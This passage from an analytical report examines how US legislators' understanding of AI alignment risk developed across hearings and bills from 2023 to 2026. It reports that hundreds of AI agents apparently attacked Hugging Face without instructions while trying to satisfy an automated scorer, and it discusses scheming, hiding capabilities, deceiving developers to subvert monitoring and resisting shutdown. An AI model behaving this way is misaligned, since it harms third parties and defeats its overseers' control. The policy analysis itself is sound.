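Even for models the bill covers, a switch helps only after somebody notices the problem, and shutting down a company's own computers would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. The bill does nothing about how companies train models, so it is best seen as a last resort. It would be more useful after an incident, because a company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, and the department would have to send Congress a report. Investigators could then examine what went wrong, and legislators would have an official account to question.

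Moran and Lieu's bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the year. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, starting in January. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. That bill could fill the largest gap if it covers training and tests inside companies.

### Which came first, interest or training

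Members who already care about AI may be the ones who seek training and ask for fellows, so if they understand AI better than their colleagues, the training may not be the reason.

The fellowships fit this second explanation quite well. Shorr found that offices made seven of ten decisions to take a fellow because of their committee assignments, so most of these offices already had technology policy to deal with. In 2023 two of the six AAAS fellows went to Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already led the Senate's AI caucus. If their offices later handled AI well, the fellows would not be the only reason.

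Beyer began his studies after entering Congress, so his interest probably came first. Foster and Lieu trained decades before frontier AI became a political subject, so their training is more likely to have contributed to their interest. But technical training can become outdated. Lieu studied computer science when programmers still wrote most AI systems as rules, and he had doubts in 2024 that his degree did not settle. Technical training also isn't essential for understanding AI. Moran, a lawyer, gave the best explanation of how developers train AI of anyone on the China committee.

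Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one. They should look at the questions members ask in the year after the fellow leaves, when nobody in the office can write those questions for the members.

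## Whether understanding lasts: the same legislators over time

Foster, Beyer and Lieu either had technical training or were getting it, so they can't show how much an ordinary member retains from a hearing or a briefing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, both lawyers, are a better test. They have worked together on AI since 2023, even though control of the Senate passed from Blumenthal's party to Hawley's in 2025.

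### Blumenthal and Hawley since 2023

On 16 May 2023, at the first of his subcommittee's AI hearings, Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest nightmare. In reply, Altman talked about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature".

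Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry, then told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was about employment, and that Altman had never told them what his worst fear was. Altman answered that the industry might cause significant harm to the world in many different ways. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal thanks him without asking what they were.

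Ten weeks later Blumenthal had a much better grasp of the subject. He had read the written testimony of his next three witnesses, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and said it reinforced people's fears. He now wanted research on countermeasures against AI that acts on its own and resists shutdown. He also distinguished among dangers from "malign actors or mistakes by AI or malign operation of AI itself", according to the July transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

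He still made mistakes. He described a system "programmed to resist any turning off", although the worry is that training could produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. He also said that all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, saying it might take a few years or a couple of decades.

The January 2026 survey of Congress counted Blumenthal among the members who take AGI seriously, and quoted his line from that speech that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy". His next point in the speech was about biological dangers. He gave the speech two and a half years before the survey, so the quotation is not evidence that his view has lasted.

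Hawley worried about different things in 2023. His "true nightmare" was one, two or three corporations controlling AI. In May he asked how models might sway voters and capture people's attention, and in July he asked about Google's stake in Anthropic and how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the chip supply. These were sensible questions about who owns AI and what they might do with it, but they weren't about whether the owners could control it.

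The senators' press releases also gave little idea of how far the July discussion had gone. Sen. Josh Hawley's release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), leads with Big Tech, supply chains and offshored jobs. Sen. Richard Blumenthal's, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, begins with election security.

### The 2025 evaluation bill

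In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that deals with alignment risk in far more detail than either had in speeches. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), anyone who develops a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as well as details of how the developer trained it. A developer who refused could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

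The programme would estimate how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists loss of control, scheming and weaponisation by an adversary as separate kinds of incident, so it meets the criterion of separating misuse from alignment risk. Loss of control includes a system pursuing goals its designers or operators did not intend. Scheming includes hiding capabilities, which is one reason a clean test result proves little, but the bill has no guidance for testers on how to allow for this. The department would have to recommend permanent rules within 360 days, based on the test results, which is a reasonable way to legislate when experts disagree.

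The definition of loss of control is too broad. It begins with any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which would include a chatbot that answers in French after a request for English. The bill also does not require incidents to be reported. Before the Hugging Face attack, officials could have asked OpenAI how it trained its models, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to tell them about the attack or stop the tests.

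*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the bill an exciting step with a handful of small issues. This suggests that the bill's definitions make sense to specialists. MIRI wants strict limits on AI, so its approval is weaker evidence that the policy is wise.

Some of the bill's approach may come from the July 2023 hearing, where Amodei told Blumenthal that without a way to measure the risks, regulation would "all be a rubber stamp". Two months later, Blumenthal and Hawley's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* proposed licensing anyway. Their 2025 bill puts measurement first and leaves licensing as something the department might recommend later. Amodei may have persuaded them, or they may have wanted a bill that more colleagues could support.

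Hawley's public case for the bill had changed less than the bill's contents. In Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), he says national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI", which is close to his list of priorities from 2023. But a memo quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) gives loss of control as its first example of what the programme would study. The public record does not show who drafted the bill's definitions, so some of this knowledge may belong to the senators' staff.

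By September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal had both raised the subject in a new setting. Hawley had questioned OpenAI about continuing its tests after it detected bad behaviour, one of the best questions any member has asked about the incident. On 15 September he and Blumenthal wrote to Senate leaders asking for a vote on their bill. They said that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that agents could wreak havoc on computer systems (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

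They were right to write about swarms, since hundreds of agents took part. But the passage draws a lesson about what the agents could do and leaves out why they did it. Still, both senators' learning has lasted. Over three years they have kept returning to the subject, turned it into legislation and responded to new evidence. Neither faces voters before 2028, so they could continue this work in the next Congress.

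### The questioners of June 2025

The House members who asked about loss of control at the China committee's hearing have had much less time to show whether their understanding lasts. House leaders kept bills on the subject off the floor before the November elections, so the evidence has to come from the members' statements, bills and caucus membership rather than their votes.

Nathaniel Moran has the strongest record, having recognized both AI's benefits and its dangers for 17 months. After the hearing, he called for investment in interpretability and control research to help oversee automated AI research, the subject he had raised with the witnesses. He cited President Trump's AI action plan of July 2025, so he was still thinking about the subject at least a month after the hearing. In July 2026 he introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu. Solender reports that during the alarm in September,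 when many colleagues demanded immediate action, Moran wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. In November he became a co-chair of the safety caucus.

Ro Khanna asked in June 2025 whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Fifteen months later, when China's president visited Washington, Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is much the same idea, applied to an international agreement. He didn't explain what inspectors should look for, which would have shown more of what he understands.

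By then Khanna had replaced Raja Krishnamoorthi as the committee's senior Democrat. Krishnamoorthi gave up his House seat to run for the Senate, Dusty Johnson ran for governor of South Dakota, and Neal Dunn decided to retire. None of the three will sit in the House that meets in January 2027.

Krishnamoorthi, Dunn and Jill Tokuda are not among the founders of the safety caucus, but this doesn't show that they have forgotten anything. A departing member has little reason to help found a caucus, and Tokuda may have had other priorities that month.

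| Member | Best later evidence of retention | Where the knowledge can be traced |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | 2025 bill, 2026 letter | Written testimony and hearings in 2023 |
| Hawley | 2025 bill, 2026 questions to OpenAI | Partly the 2023 hearings, then published accounts of the attack |
| Moran | Kill switch bill, safety caucus | Unclear, since he explained training before any witness explained it to him |
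| Khanna | Call for inspections in 2026 | Unclear |
| Krishnamoorthi | None clear | Anthropic's published experiments |
| Tokuda | None clear | Testimony at the hearing |
| Dunn | None clear | Anthropic's published experiments, perhaps the 2024 Task Force |
| Dusty Johnson | None clear | Unclear |

"None clear" describes the public record, not the member's memory.

### Briefed and unbriefed peers

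The House of Lords looks like a good place to study whether the effects of briefings last, because most peers sit for life. About 46 peers had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026, and a researcher could compare what signatories and other peers said in the January 2026 debate on AI.

The comparison would be hard to interpret, though, because many signatories may have signed without a briefing, and some peers will have learned about AI from the Lords inquiry of 2023 or their own careers. Crediting a good speech in January to a briefing would require the date of the peer's meeting, which only ControlAI and the peer could supply, and the peer's earlier speeches.

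### The alarm of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave up his shares in the company. He had worked in the industry for three years, mostly at OpenAI and only four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI might cause human extinction. On 12 September Amodei urged AI companies to slow down, and within hours Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

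Congress had only a few working days left before the midterm elections. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. Others started a caucus for small AI businesses. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws and let the government block unsafe models. They had not published a text as of 15 September.

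On 16 September, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides, Lieu and Lori Trahan led the letter. Johnson let the recess go ahead. He had already told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China".

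Several Republicans distrusted the companies' motives. In Prior (2026), *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, Troy Downing, a former research scientist at New York University's mathematics institute, said that any executive who predicts doom could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott suspected that big companies wanted regulation to suppress smaller competitors.

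Knott's suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small one. Downing's argument is weaker, because a company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals, which is presumably why Amodei asked all of them to slow down. Neither argument fits Coxon very well, since he lost money by speaking out. Even if every executive had a selfish motive, it would still be true that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions. France's parliamentary rapporteurs made a similar mistake in 2024 about the people who wanted to pause AI.

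Other members disagreed about whether the subject was difficult. The Democrat Greg Landsman compared AI regulation with reducing the national debt and said, "This is so straightforward." The Republican Ralph Norman, asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, replied, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it." Norman's view was more accurate, but he offered no plan for understanding the subject.

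### The Sanders and Casar bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a proposal to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He was already concerned about AI in March, when he introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cite experts' warnings of catastrophe.

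The bill, unveiled on 23 September, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. This approach suits alignment risk because it regulates development as well as release. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

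The definitions are much less careful. In a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is closer to the usual meaning of AGI, and a regulator could argue that some current models already meet it. The second deals directly with loss of control but is hard to test safely.

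The bill would also ban "precursor" abilities, which include helping to design weapons, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call. The first is a misuse risk and the second an alignment risk. Models have already deceived people in tests, so the ban, read literally, could cover models that people use every day, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

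*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gets the scale of the Hugging Face attack right, with more than 1,000 agents and tens of thousands of messages. But it quotes messages such as "We should obey collective" without mentioning that many of the tasks were impossible or that the agents were trying to satisfy an automated scorer, so readers would probably imagine a revolt. The quotations come from the outside investigation, which explained the agents' motives, so the bill's sponsors had access to that explanation.

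Even some allies wanted something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

### Attention and understanding

In August, 19 House members had signed Casar's letter asking for AI executives to testify about the Hugging Face attack. In September, 107 signed the letter about the recess. The comparison is imperfect because the letters asked for different things, an election was approaching, and more details and incidents had become public in between. But Coxon's resignation did much to cause the alarm in September, and in his statement he mainly told Congress how worried people inside the companies were. He did not explain how a model could come to have dangerous aims.

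A member who learned only from the alarm would therefore be in much the same position as someone who had signed ControlAI's statement. They would know that experts were frightened without necessarily understanding why. That knowledge is still useful, because it may lead a member to ask for a briefing.

Some of the September proposals fit that description. Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer promoted a bill under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards for identifying AI agents on a network, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Such standards could have helped a company in Hugging Face's position, but they would not have changed what OpenAI's training rewarded or how OpenAI contained its tests.

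The members who showed the most understanding in September had mostly shown it before. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on a bill from 2025. Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting the FRONTIER Act, and Lieu and Moran were promoting their kill switch bill, both from July. The alarm brought more attention to bills these members had already written.

### After the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, and some of the September effort continued. Whitesides, who had helped lead the recess letter, launched the safety caucus. It has 29 founding members, far fewer than the 107 who signed the letter, but joining a caucus takes more commitment, and the founders may not have invited everyone. Senate Democrats were still discussing a select committee, and none of the September proposals had become law.

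Much of the public discussion had meanwhile moved to another AI story. On 23 November the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members say they will investigate when Democrats take control. Its entries for 22 and 23 November are about Nvidia, export controls and the Commerce Department. Schumer, Hakeem Jeffries and Casar, who had all spoken about AI safety in September, were among those reacting. They may well return to AI safety, and the tracker has a separate category for AI companies, but new investigations will compete for the same staff and hearing time.

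### What erodes or distorts understanding

Elections and retirements are the most obvious way legislatures lose what their members have learned. Of the six House members who asked about loss of control or safety in June 2025, three will have left the House 18 months later. Senators serve six-year terms, which partly explains why Blumenthal and Hawley have had time to turn hearings into a bill and then return to it.

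A party's position can distort what its members are willing to say. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX". Obernolte, a Republican who has warned of a "Chernobyl moment", told reporters he thought Trump was objecting to excessive regulation, which is a generous reading of the post. Obernolte kept his own view but avoided telling voters that the president was wrong. Hawley signed his letter with Blumenthal the day after the post, so a party leader's position doesn't determine what every member will say.

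All 107 signatories of the recess letter were Democrats, although the Democratic whip, Katherine Clark, said the next day that AI was "not a Republican or Democratic issue". Members who see AI mainly as a party dispute may pay more attention to who is speaking than to the evidence, as the Danish politicians did with schools.

The idea of a race with China causes a different problem. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". This assumes that the winner would control it, which people worried about alignment risk doubt. Speaker Johnson's warning about losing the race was also about speed, not control. Competition with China is a real problem, and a member can take both that and alignment risk seriously, as Moran does.

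Accurate memories can also go out of date. A senator who remembered everything said at the May 2023 hearing, but had learned nothing since, would badly misjudge the models of 2026. Altman described GPT-4 there as a tool that people largely control, which was fair for a chatbot but is a poor description of agents that spend days pursuing a plan of their own. Marcus told senators that AGI might be 50 years away, though he also warned that it would have profound effects.

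### Whether documents outlast people

Definitions in bills seem to last longer than most members' interest. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" certain abilities, including matching or exceeding human cognitive performance. Sanders and Casar use almost the same words in their 2026 summary. Their staff may have copied the earlier bill, or both documents may draw on a third text.

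The Sanders and Casar summary keeps wording from the 2025 bill's definition of superintelligence but drops an important condition. Under the bill, a system counted as superintelligent only if it could work on its own for long periods, match people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. In the summary, matching people across a broad range of tasks is enough. Someone reading only the later definition would not learn why the earlier one also mentioned control.

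A better example is the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), which defines a critical safety incident partly as a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. California's 2025 law uses nearly identical words. The definition separates staged tests from other settings, as the accuracy tests require, and it passed from one legislature to another without any member having to remember it. Obernolte and Trahan also improved on California's law by dropping its condition that a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would not have met that condition, because nobody was hurt.

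Documents can preserve mistakes too. The 2025 bill sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it, so the threshold could stay in force long after everyone involved knew it was wrong.

All these bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, although anyone can copy their text into new ones. Hearing records last longer, but they help only if someone reads them. Marcus's correction of Blumenthal takes up a few lines in a volume of almost 1,500 pages, most of which are a single report that an advocacy group submitted for the record. A new member's aide could learn a lot from that exchange, but would first need to know it exists.
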